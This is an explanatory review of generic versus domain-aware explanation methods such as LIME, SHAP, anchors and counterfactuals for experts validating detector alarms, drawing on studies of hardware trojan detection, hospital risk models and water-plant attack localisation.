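# Explanations in domain terms and model-agnostic explanations for experts in safety-critical detection

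## The two kinds of explanation and what experts need them for

A detection model is a machine-learning model that scores cases, such as photographs of moles, network connections or program files, by how likely they are to involve the problem it was built to detect. When a score passes a set threshold, the model flags the case, and an expert has to decide what the flag means. Explanations of a flag come in two broad kinds. A generic explanation ranks or highlights the model's raw inputs, such as columns in a table, pixels in an image or tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. A domain-aware explanation uses concepts that practitioners already use, such as a clinical sign, a type of attack or a component of a plant.

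The expert first validates the detection by checking whether it is correct. If it is, the expert plans remediation, deciding what to treat, isolate, repair or test next. Both tasks draw on a longer-running judgement about how far to trust the model.

Hardware trojan detection shows how much checking experts may have to do. Hardware trojans are malicious circuits inserted into a chip's design, and software patches cannot remove them once the chip is made. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2026) tested a detector on 11,392 logic gates, 72 of which belonged to trojans. The detector flagged 50 trojan gates and 54 harmless ones, so an engineer who accepted every flag would have been wrong slightly more than half the time. The detector missed the other 22 trojan gates.

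How much trust such a detector deserves depends on where it is used. When the researchers held out one serial-port circuit at a time and trained on all the others, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.80, where F1 accounts for both missed trojans and false alarms and 1 is perfect detection. On larger benchmark circuits with different architectures, it reached 0.06. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguish two kinds of trust that people tend to confuse: trusting one prediction enough to act on it, and trusting a model to behave reasonably after deployment. The goal for both is calibrated trust, which means relying on the model when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong. More trust is therefore not always better, because it can lead to over-reliance, which means accepting wrong output. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road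 to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, cite earlier experiments in which explanations from a bad model made people more likely to trust it, even when it was clearly wrong.

Experts in safety-critical detection usually know a great deal about their field and little about machine learning. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) call them operators and contrast them with developers, who know machine learning well but know little about the field. The researchers judge that LIME and SHAP, the two best-known generic methods, suit developers and auditors best. In *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*, Wong describes a translation problem in which experts do not know what to do with the explanations that machine learning produces.

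An explanation is called "actionable" if it helps someone decide what to do. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defines an actionable insight about a model as one that informs decisions people would not otherwise have made, and calls for researchers to test this instead of assuming it. For an expert facing a flag, the natural test is whether the explanation helps them choose a correct next step, judged by what they then do. Researchers on loan decisions use the word differently, for advice on what an applicant could change to get another answer.

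### How LIME and SHAP work

Both methods can work without access to the model's internals. Software computes a model-agnostic explanation from only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same code can still be used if a neural network replaces a random forest.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, rests on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. It proceeds as follows:

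1. Rewrite the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of an email or the patches of an image.
2. Make many variants of the case by removing parts at random, and record the model's score for each.
3. Give more weight to variants that stay close to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a short weighted sum, to those scores. Its weights are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for

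$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the detector, *g* is a candidate from a family *G* of simple models, and π measures how close a variant lies to the case *x*. The loss *L* adds up the squared differences between the scores of *f* and *g*, each weighted by closeness, and Ω penalizes complexity. A sum with fifty terms would usually fit better than one with five, but far fewer people would read it, so the objective combines fit and complexity in a single quantity. In practice, the LIME paper sets a fixed limit on the number of terms. Its opening example is a model's diagnosis of flu, where sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

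LIME has two weaknesses that matter to an expert. First, it generates variants at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the procedure involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Second, the choice of parts limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". A list of present and absent patches cannot explain this label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

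SHAP starts from a problem in game theory: how to divide a team's winnings fairly when the players' contributions depend on who else is playing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the prediction as the winnings. The share of feature *i* is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

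*F* is the full set of features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected score when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in that score when feature *i* becomes known in addition to those in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. So the formula gives the average change in expected score when *i* is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time.

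Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only SHAP values have all three of the following properties. The numbers sum to the model's output (local accuracy). A missing feature gets zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every situation, that feature's number does not fall (consistency). Exact computation is slow because 30 features already have more than a billion subsets, so practical versions approximate. Kernel SHAP does this with a regression much like LIME's but with different weights, and it works on any model. Deep SHAP is faster on neural networks because it uses their internal structure.

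### One alarm, worked through

Suppose a login monitor gives a score of 0.10 with no information about the session. The score is 0.40 with only a burst of failed logins, 0.20 with only a new country, and 0.90 with both. The two features can be added in only two orders.

| Order | Failed logins add | New country adds |
|---|---|---|
| Failed logins first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
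| New country first | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The two values sum to 0.80, which is exactly the distance from 0.10 to 0.90.

If the effects of the two signals simply added up, the score with both would be 0.50. The other 0.40 comes from their occurring together, and the Shapley calculation splits it evenly between them. An analyst who sees only "0.50 and 0.30" cannot tell that half of the total comes from the combination.

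LIME gives different numbers for the same alarm. If each missing signal halves a variant's weight, the best-fitting sum starts from −0.08, adds about 0.57 for failed logins and 0.37 for the new country, and reaches 0.86 instead of 0.90. This illustrates Lundberg and Lee's objection that LIME's weights are a matter of judgement and that local accuracy can suffer. Both calculations are correct, so two sound methods can disagree about one prediction. They also disagree on real detectors. Across the hardware-trojan test gates, Whitten and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.30 between LIME's and SHAP's scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

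Restating the alarm as "password guessing from a new location" adds a cause: somebody is trying passwords on an account that is not theirs. The analyst can check this by seeing whether the failures hit one account or many, and by asking the account's owner about travel. Knowing the cause also helps the analyst decide what to do next. If one of the guesses succeeded, the analyst resets the password, closes open sessions and reviews what the intruder did; if none did, blocking the source may be enough. These steps come not from the numbers 0.50 and 0.30 but from security experts' knowledge of attacks, which somebody had to attach to the alarm.

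The same addition can make the restatement wrong. An employee abroad who has forgotten a password would produce the same two signals and the same score. The label distinguishes that employee from an attacker even though the monitor never did.

Whitten and colleagues set out a similar contrast for chips. In a typical SHAP line from their study, a feature called LGFi, the number of inputs to the logic gates two levels upstream, added 0.12 to the probability of a trojan. Their domain-aware version describes the features together as many inputs feeding a gate close to an output, a pattern that fits a trigger activated by a rare combination of signals. An engineer can go to that part of the circuit and look for the trigger. They argue that this helps with both validation and remediation, which seems plausible, but they compared wordings, agreement and running times, and they list the lack of a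 study with working engineers as a limitation.

### Access and vocabulary are separate questions

"Model-agnostic" describes what access a method needs to the model, while "domain-aware" describes the vocabulary of the result. Methods exist with both properties, with either one alone, and with neither, although papers often present the two as mutually exclusive.

| | Generic vocabulary | Domain vocabulary |
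|---|---|---|
| Needs only inputs and outputs | LIME over patches of an image | LIME over a patient's named symptoms |
| Needs the model's internals | A Grad-CAM heatmap, which uses a network's internal signals to mark influential regions | A melanoma model that predicts the signs dermatologists look for and diagnoses from them |

The hardware-trojan comparison shows how easily the two are confused. It classifies SHAP as model-agnostic, but the version it used, TreeExplainer, uses the structure of the detector's decision trees. Its criticism of the SHAP and LIME scores is about the vocabulary they share.

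Keeping the questions apart also shows that a team need not replace a working detector to get an explanation in better terms. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, count this among the attractions of their approach: a model may run on word embeddings (long lists of numbers that stand for words) while its explanation names the words themselves. There are several ways to reach domain terms:

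- Give the model meaningful inputs in the first place. If it runs on temperature and heart rate, a plain SHAP ranking is already in a clinician's language.
- Have the model predict named concepts and base its output on them.
- Group or translate features afterwards, for example by combining three measurements of shade on a hillside into one called "light level".
- Express the explanation as a rule or a physical relation. The "anchors" of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, are if-then rules that nearly always fix the prediction whatever the other inputs are.
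- Have a language model write the explanation as text.

The hillside example comes from *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022), which draws on projects in five fields and concludes that models are only as interpretable as their features. In a child-welfare project, the features were already in readable English, but they still caused most of the screeners' confusion. One expert could not see why missing birth dates for both parents should lower a child's estimated risk.

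In one cybersecurity project, a detector looked for infected machines that try one computer-generated web domain after another until they reach their controller. Its features included the number of failed lookups and the randomness of the domain names, but the analysts found the raw log of lookups more useful because they needed to investigate the actual domains. This is a report from practice, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that domain terms need not be abstract.

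### Faithful to the model, familiar to the expert

Like the password-guessing label, any explanation in this area can make sense to an expert and still misdescribe the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. An explanation can have one without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce convincing ones, but they may not describe what the model did. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

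For methods that imitate the model with a simpler one, as LIME does, fidelity is a partial measure of faithfulness. It is how well the simple model's predictions match the original's, averaged over a set of cases. Balagopalan and colleagues measured it on four datasets, including one on deaths in intensive care. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between subgroups such as men and women, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the overall average. High average fidelity is therefore weak evidence that the simple model matches the original for a particular patient. Fidelity is also weaker than faithfulness because a simple model can reach the same answers for different reasons.

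Expert alignment is how closely an explanation matches the reasons an expert in the field would give. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two models that both correctly predict a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One explanation cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress. The other cites a temperature of 102°F, a raised heart rate and a positive result on a standard checklist for inflammation. Only the second resembles how clinicians would reason. *T-FIX* scores explanations automatically, using a language model to split each one into single claims, discard those with no basis in the patient's data, and compare the rest with criteria that experts have approved. The score measures only the text, so a model could score highly even if it relied on something that isn't in the text.

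Generic methods are at a disadvantage because single pixels and tokens are too small to mean much to an expert. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether standard techniques could combine them into groups that experts would recognise. On chest X-rays, the best technique scored 0.34 out of 1 for overlap with anatomical structures. On images from gallbladder surgery, treating the whole image as one group scored 0.46, higher than any method that tried to find the organs. The methods did poorly, but the measure is also flawed, because it can reward a group that gives a surgeon no information.

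### What each kind costs

The advantages of generic methods are largely practical. They need no expert labels, and the same software works in every field. A team can replace its detector without users having to learn a new form of explanation, and it can compare two candidate models on equal terms. Generic methods are also quick on tabular data. Whitten and colleagues explained all 11,392 test gates in about 13 seconds with SHAP and 278 seconds with LIME. Explaining large image models takes longer; in 2016 the LIME paper reported around ten minutes for a single picture.

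Domain-aware explanations take up experts' time, because experts have to decide which concepts matter and often have to mark them in the data. Jin and colleagues used surgical images in which surgeons had outlined the organs, and they say such annotations are too expensive to collect at the scale needed for training. Havaldar and colleagues mention one earlier study that needed seven physicians to annotate 18 explanations of sepsis diagnoses, and another that needed four weeks of interviews with 11 astronomers. Little of this work carries over to other fields, because different fields use different concepts.

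Their own approach takes less of the experts' time. A language model drafts the criteria for each task from the research literature and the experts correct the draft once, after which scoring needs no further expert work. The experts left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged, perhaps because the drafts were good, or because people tend to leave a reasonable-looking draft alone.

Building the vocabulary into the detector can also make it less accurate. For their domain-aware method, Whitten and colleagues trained 31 small classifiers, one for every combination of five circuit features, and combined their votes. With the original voting weights, only 1.7% of the ensemble's flags were correct, compared with 48% for the single detector they paired with LIME and SHAP. Different weights and a stricter threshold raised the ensemble's figure to 78%, but it then found only 35% of the trojan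 gates, while the single detector had found 69%.

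## Patients at risk: generic explanations of measurements clinicians already use

Hospital risk models are the most favourable setting for generic explanations because their inputs are heart rates, oxygen settings and blood test results, which nurses and doctors read every day.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of explanation for a neural network that estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The network learned from 284,302 hospital admissions and uses 55 inputs, many of which staff record repeatedly during a stay. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians from two American university health systems judged the explanations for five synthetic high-risk patients, which the researchers made by altering real records.

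### One patient, three explanations

The published example is a patient about 26 hours after admission who was receiving extra oxygen. (Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, and this patient's setting was higher.)

The attribution explanation uses Integrated Gradients to score each measurement at each point in time. The score estimates how far that value moves the prediction from the prediction for a baseline patient. Here, the oxygen setting at 25.8 hours scored 4.5 standard deviations above the average. Brown and colleagues describe all three of their methods as model-agnostic, but Integrated Gradients requires access to the network's internal gradients.

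A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the case that would have received a different answer. The method in this study looks for the smallest set of measurements to swap:

$$\min_{A} \; |A| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_{A \leftarrow d}) < \tau$$

Here *x* is the patient's record, *A* is the set of measurements that the method replaces with those of another patient *d*, and τ is the cutoff for the riskiest 5% of patients. For the example patient, four swaps were enough: a lower heart rate, a lower breathing rate, a lower oxygen setting and a higher blood pressure.

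An anchor works in the opposite direction. It is a rule *R* that keeps the prediction where it is:

$$P\big(f(z) \ge \tau \;\big|\; z \text{ satisfies } R\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here *z* is a randomly altered version of the record and δ is a small tolerance for exceptions. The patient's rule had four conditions: lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen) above 1.4 at 20.4 hours and, at 25.8 hours, oxygen above 21%, breathing rate above 20 and heart rate above 92. While all four hold, changes to the other measurements are unlikely to take the patient out of the top 5%.

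Neither explanation is a treatment plan. The counterfactual only describes what a less sick patient's chart would look like. Staff had raised the oxygen in response to the illness, so a nurse who turned it down could harm the patient, even though the score would move toward the counterfactual.

Before seeing any explanation, each clinician picked and ranked the five measurements that seemed most important. After each explanation, they could revise their ranking, and they rated the explanation from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

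| Average result per explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Anchor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Measurements ranked differently afterwards | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution scored highest on every measure, by small but statistically significant margins. The margins on trust and understanding were no longer significant when clinicians rated each type in general at the end. The difference was larger in the written comments, where 15 of 24 on attribution were positive and 15 of 23 on counterfactuals were negative. Physicians rated explanations as more important after using them, while nurses' ratings did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because nurses' work follows set protocols more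 closely. Eighteen of the 39 clinicians wanted to see more than one type of explanation together.

Only the ranking changes show what clinicians did rather than what they said, and the ranking task probably favours attribution, since a list of scores is easier to copy into a ranking than a rule is. The study also cannot show whether the added trust was calibrated, because every patient was at high risk and the clinicians never had a false alarm to reject.

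### What a familiar name leaves out

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German cardiovascular staff, 12 of them cardiologists, about a prototype that uses seven blood values to warn of decompensation, a dangerous worsening of heart failure. Each interviewee saw the prediction for the same patient explained by a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals and a one-sentence anchor.

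Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, mostly because they could take in the chart at a glance. They would consult the counterfactuals when a prediction looked doubtful, and one cardiologist proposed showing SHAP by default with the counterfactuals a click away. Ten ranked the anchor last. It used only two blood values, and the most common complaint was that it was obvious. "I already knew that," an internist said. Others objected that its risk band of 67% to 100% was too wide to help them decide which patient to see first. Some liked the quick cutoffs, and one thought the rule would suit a letter to a general practitioner.

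The counterfactuals caused more serious problems. Six interviewees misread the three alternatives as successive measurements of one patient. Six thought the table could help them choose a treatment, but others considered that use dangerous. One row showed a lower risk with a higher haemoglobin level, and a cardiologist worried that a colleague might wrongly order a transfusion in response. The same cardiologist rejected a sodium level of 155 as "incompatible with life". Another interviewee pointed out that doctors cannot directly change NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain. A counterfactual method could avoid such suggestions by considering only changes that treatment can safely bring about, but someone with clinical knowledge would have to set those limits.

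Even the popular SHAP chart lacked information that clinicians wanted. A heart failure nurse asked for normal ranges, because a blood value and its contribution to the score do not show whether the value is abnormal. A cardiologist wanted to see how values had changed, since a steep rise can matter more than a single reading. Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, heard similar requests from 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, and three wanted the likely reason for a deterioration. One nurse suggested that an alert should name a possible sepsis trigger instead of just a temperature or heart rate.

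So clinical input names only partly translate an explanation into the clinician's language, and some of the missing parts are riskier to add than others. Normal ranges and trends carry little risk, because anyone can check a normal range and a trend only displays data the hospital already has. "Possible sepsis" is riskier because it is a diagnosis, and a model trained to predict transfers to intensive care may never have computed one. It could mislead in the same way as the "password guessing" label on a login alarm.

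The form of the reasoning matters too. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten Italian clinicians predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed or could go home. Each prediction came with three explanations that used the same clinical inputs:

- a SHAP chart;
- a small decision tree from a method called AraucanaXAI, which creates artificial patients similar to the real one and fits a tree to the model's answers for them;
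- a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how variables affect one another's probabilities.

Infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation 72% of the time. Emergency physicians chose it 44% of the time and the tree 36%. One emergency physician, thinking aloud during the task, liked the tree because it resembled emergency doctors' mental flowcharts. But the two clinicians who thought aloud spent longer on the tree, averaging more than 30 seconds, compared with 17 on SHAP. The Bayesian network scored lowest, but the comparison is not quite fair to it because SHAP and the tree explained the same model, while the network was a separate model with its own predictions.

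### Adding clinical text to the chart

If a chart of familiar measurements still lacks context, a language model could supply it. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents a software package that does this. A developer gives the package readable feature names, a description of each feature, some background on the task and the type of reader. The package sends these to a GPT model with the SHAP values and the chart, and the model writes an explanation.

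Their example is a patient to whom a model gave a 0.76 probability of liver disease. The largest contribution, +0.30, came from AST, an enzyme that damaged liver cells release. The text adds that the patient's level of 324 is much higher than normal, which is the kind of context the heart failure nurse wanted. The next largest, +0.20, came from another enzyme, GGT, for which the text mentions liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The liver model used laboratory results and demographic data and had no information about drinking. The GPT model added this medically reasonable possibility from its general knowledge, and a reader could easily mistake it for the liver model's finding.

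Five laypeople and two doctors rated how well they understood three versions, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | SHAP chart alone | Chart with generic text | Chart with contextual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople (5) | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors (2) | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

The context clearly helped laypeople. For the two doctors, contextual text was only marginally better than generic text. They could already interpret the chart and preferred short explanations. This fits the idea that domain terms add little for people who already know what the inputs mean, but two doctors are far too few to establish it. The published text also came from the package's setting for general readers, so the doctors may have been rating text not meant for them.

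Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, describe a larger experiment in which 63 clinicians judged predictions of how much blood a patient would need in chest surgery. The clinicians saw the prediction alone, with a SHAP chart, or with the chart and a written clinical explanation. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), the paper on the experiment, reports that clinicians accepted the advice most readily when they had the clinical explanation. Acceptance here meant moving their own estimate towards the model's, which helps the patient only if the model's estimate is better.

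The two results are compatible. The liver text mostly explained what blood tests measure, which doctors already know, while a clinical explanation of a surgical prediction may connect the measurements to the decision at hand. The best-performing version in the surgical experiment was also the only one with sentences in it, which may be a simpler explanation for the result.

### Chart or sentence

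In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested how much an explanation's format alone matters. They used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates cancer risk from symptoms and patient characteristics, and recruited 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

One fictitious patient is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, poor appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer estimates her risk of stomach or gullet cancer at 31.9%. The researchers explained such estimates with SHAP and a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which resets one feature at a time to its value for a healthy 40-year-old and records the change in risk. Without the swallowing difficulty, this patient's risk would be 30.8 percentage points lower, or about 1%. Resetting only her age would lower it by 28.7 points.

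Occlusion-1 is easy to put into words, but its values do not add up to the prediction. The six shown for this patient sum to about 108 points, more than three times her total risk. When features act in combination, Occlusion-1 assigns the full combined effect to each of them. SHAP divides that effect among the features, which makes its values harder to describe in a sentence.

Everyone saw SHAP as a chart. Half of each group also saw Occlusion-1 as a chart, and the other half saw it as text. With the two formats pooled, both groups said they understood Occlusion-1 better than SHAP. Among the public, however, this advantage came largely from the text format rather than from simpler content. The difference was 0.80 points on a scale from 0 to 10 when Occlusion-1 was text, and 0.04 when both explanations were charts.

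The medical students' results are less clear. They also rated the Occlusion-1 text significantly higher than the SHAP chart for understanding, but they rated the Occlusion-1 chart about as high as the text. For trust, only the Occlusion-1 chart scored significantly higher than the SHAP chart. The researchers did not test SHAP as text because they saw no honest way to put it into simple sentences, so the experiment could not fully separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its format.

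This is a problem for any comparison of domain-aware with generic explanations, because the domain-aware version is often a sentence or a label and the generic version a chart or a heatmap. If experts prefer the sentence, the reason may be its clinical concepts or just that it is text. Researchers cannot simply subtract a bonus for text, because experts may prefer visuals. One of the cardiologists whom Haas and colleagues interviewed said that in everyday practice "visualization beats text", and in their study, too, each method had its own format. A fair test would hold format and length constant, for example by comparing a sentence that lists the three top features with an equally long sentence that interprets them clinically. *ContextualSHAP* comes closer to this than the surgical experiment does, because two of its versions put different text beside the same chart. The gain between those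 two versions was 0.64 points for laypeople and 0.3 for doctors.

### What clinicians said and what they did

Most of the evidence so far consists of ratings from small groups, which is typical of the field. Gambetti and colleagues reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support. The median study had about 16 participants, the range was 3 to 116, and only nine studies had 30 or more. Small panels are still used. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), five clinicians from one institution rated the SHAP explanations.

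Clinicians' overall view was positive in 20 of the 31 evaluations, neutral in 11 and negative in none. Approval seems easy to win, so it is a poor way to tell good explanations from bad ones. It also does not reliably accompany better decisions. In one cardiology study in the survey, LIME explanations made clinicians more confident without changing what they decided. In a neurology study, clinicians who found the explanations clearer tended to perform worse. Physicians' estimates of surgical risk did improve in another study after they used the system, but they saw the model's risk score along with its three main factors, so the score alone may have been responsible.

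*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* separates the effect of the advice from that of the explanation. In this experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for a series of patients, sometimes with no help, sometimes with an AI suggestion, and sometimes with the suggestion and a simple display of feature importance. The suggestion strongly influenced their doses, but adding the explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors who said they found the explanation useful were no more likely to have been influenced by it. If that holds more widely, the ratings that Brown, Haas, Bergomi and their colleagues collected are a weak guide to how an explanation would affect decisions on a ward. Studies of physicians' behaviour in realistic conditions would be a better guide, but Nagendran and Festor (2024), who studied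 intensive-care physicians given unsafe AI advice, note that there are hardly any.

Bergomi and colleagues recorded whether clinicians agreed with each prediction. They chose cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were. Ten clinicians judged ten cases each and agreed with the prediction in 86 of the 100 judgements. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%), despite familiar measurements and a well-liked SHAP chart.

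We can't tell whether the explanations caused the over-reliance, because no clinician judged the cases without them. "Wrong" also meant different from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and many of these patients were probably borderline. Still, the clinicians had rated SHAP as the explanation that most helped them make a proper decision. Bergomi and colleagues call this rating "actionability", but it measures the clinicians' opinion of the explanation, not whether their decisions were correct.

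Rahman's interviews suggest that explanations may change so little in intensive care partly because clinicians can check the patient directly. The participants saw alerts for two patients, each with explanations from two methods that disagreed. For one patient, only one of the methods listed the vital sign that had set off the alarm. Most participants were not troubled by this. Twelve of the 14 said they would treat an explanation as a prompt to review the patient and weigh it against everything else they knew, and six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But both alerts were correct, so the interviews cannot show whether a convincing explanation of a false alarm would have made the clinicians slower to dismiss it.

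## Water and chemical plants: finding the tampered sensor

In water-treatment and chemical plants, sensors measure levels, flows and pressures, a controller reads the measurements, and actuators such as pumps and valves carry out its commands. An attacker who gets into the control network can replace a sensor's reading or an actuator's command with a false one. For example, if the controller receives a low reading for a full tank, it keeps the water running until the tank overflows.

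As in the hospital studies, the expert already uses the names of the model's inputs. In SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore that researchers use for security experiments, LIT101 is the level sensor on the first tank and MV101 is the valve that fills it. An engineer can therefore see where to look from even a generic attribution.

Unlike in the hospital, researchers can check whether an explanation points to the right place, because they staged the attacks on SWaT and recorded which components they tampered with. Plant operators also have less opportunity to check an alarm for themselves than a nurse who can look at the patient, because they see much of the plant through readings that may be false. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a campaign against US water, energy and government sites, under way since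 at least March 2026, in which attackers changed the values on operators' screens.

### How the detector raises an alarm

Recorded attacks are rare, so most detectors of this kind learn only what normal operation looks like. At each time step, the detector uses a window of recent readings to predict the next value for every sensor and actuator. It then compares the predictions with what the plant reports:

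$$s_j = (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2, \qquad \text{alarm if } \; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j > \tau$$

Here *x* is the reported value of component *j*, *x̂* is the predicted value, *d* is the number of components and τ is the threshold. Developers usually set τ so high that normal data almost never exceeds it.

The alarm applies to the whole plant, and the simplest way to explain it is to rank the components by their errors *s*. This ranking is faithful to the detector, because the detector added up these same errors, but it can still direct the operator to the wrong component. Suppose an attacker forces the valve MV101 open. The tank level departs from its prediction, and then other components respond to the level. The level sensor, LIT101, may have the largest error even though it is working correctly.

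One early study found the tampered component among the few largest errors in eight of ten SWaT attacks, and another succeeded on both attacks it tried. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) ran a much larger test in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, with 156 manipulations: 43 from SWaT, 24 from a water-distribution testbed called WADI, and 89 that they created in a simulator of a chemical process. They trained two statistical detectors (AR and PASAD), which treat each component separately, and three neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM).

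| Detector | Manipulations detected | Tampered component ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

Even the best detector on this measure gave the tampered component the largest error in just under 39% of cases. The two statistical models detected the most manipulations but were the worst at locating them. Fung and colleagues think this is because a model that treats components separately cannot recognise that one component is merely responding to another.

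AvgRank, a measure that they introduced, is the average position of the tampered component as a share of the whole list:

$$\text{AvgRank} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r_i}{d_i}$$

For manipulation *i*, *r* is the position of the tampered component and *d* is the number of components in that plant. Lower scores are better, and a random order would score about 0.5. Multiplying the score by the number of components in the plant gives the average number an operator would have to check to reach the tampered one. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis*, count 51 variables in SWaT and 123 in WADI, so the CNN's score of 0.187 would mean checking about 10 components on SWaT or 23 on WADI. Individual results varied widely around the average. The CNN ranked the tampered component in the top five more than half the time, but outside the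 top ten almost a third of the time.

### Why better attribution methods did worse at first

Fung and colleagues then tried eight attribution methods from other areas of machine learning. Four are model-agnostic: LIME, SHAP, LEMNA (a method designed for security models) and a counterfactual method that replaces one component's values with normal ones. The other four use a neural network's internal gradients, and the simplest is the saliency map.

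In a preliminary test, the researchers altered only one component in a stretch of normal data. Saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA did best, generally beating the ranking by raw error. On the real and simulated attacks, the order reversed and raw error did better. At the moment of the alarm, raw error scored 0.187 with the CNN, while the three methods scored between 0.22 and 0.26 (lower is better). In a running plant, the rest of the process has time to react to a change, which the preliminary test did not reproduce.

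In one attack on SWaT, for example, the attacker raised the reading of AIT504, a chemical sensor, which caused part of the plant's reverse-osmosis filtration to shut down. The sensor's own error was too small to set off the alarm. The detector raised the alarm more than 100 seconds later, when the rest of the process had responded and many components looked abnormal.

An alarm at the very start of an attack causes the opposite difficulty, because the detectors in this study looked at the last 50 time steps and that window was still full of normal data. Attribution mostly worked best for alarms between 50 and 100 steps after the attack began. Only 10 of the CNN's 103 detections fell in that period, while 52 came earlier and 41 later.

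All three methods improved when the researchers instead chose a window that began exactly when the attack did. LEMNA's score with the GRU detector fell from 0.242 to 0.083, which on a plant the size of SWaT means checking 4 components instead of 12. An operator facing a live alarm cannot choose this window because nobody yet knows when the attack began, but an investigator working later from stored data can try several starting points.

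Attribution can also help investigators with attacks that the detector missed. With a well-chosen window, LEMNA located the tampered component about equally well whether the CNN had detected the attack (0.112) or missed it (0.106). Ranking by raw error was much worse for missed attacks (0.334) than for detected ones (0.164), because an attack that causes little error leaves little basis for ranking components. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend using attribution for analysis after an incident as well as in the control room, which makes it more useful for planning repairs than for the first minutes of a response.

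### Valves that are only open or closed

Even with well-timed windows, the results depended heavily on the type of component the attacker had tampered with. LEMNA with the CNN scored 0.034 for actuators with continuous settings, 0.085 for sensors, and 0.291 for actuators with discrete states such as on and off. On SWaT, these scores would mean checking about 2, 4 and 15 components, respectively.

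The researchers think this probably happens because attribution methods treat an on/off value as a point on a continuous scale. A method that changes each input slightly to see how the output changes will test a valve that is 5% open, a state that the valve doesn't have and the detector has never received as input. Another difficulty is probably that both states are normal on their own. An open valve is suspicious only in combination with something else, such as a full tank.

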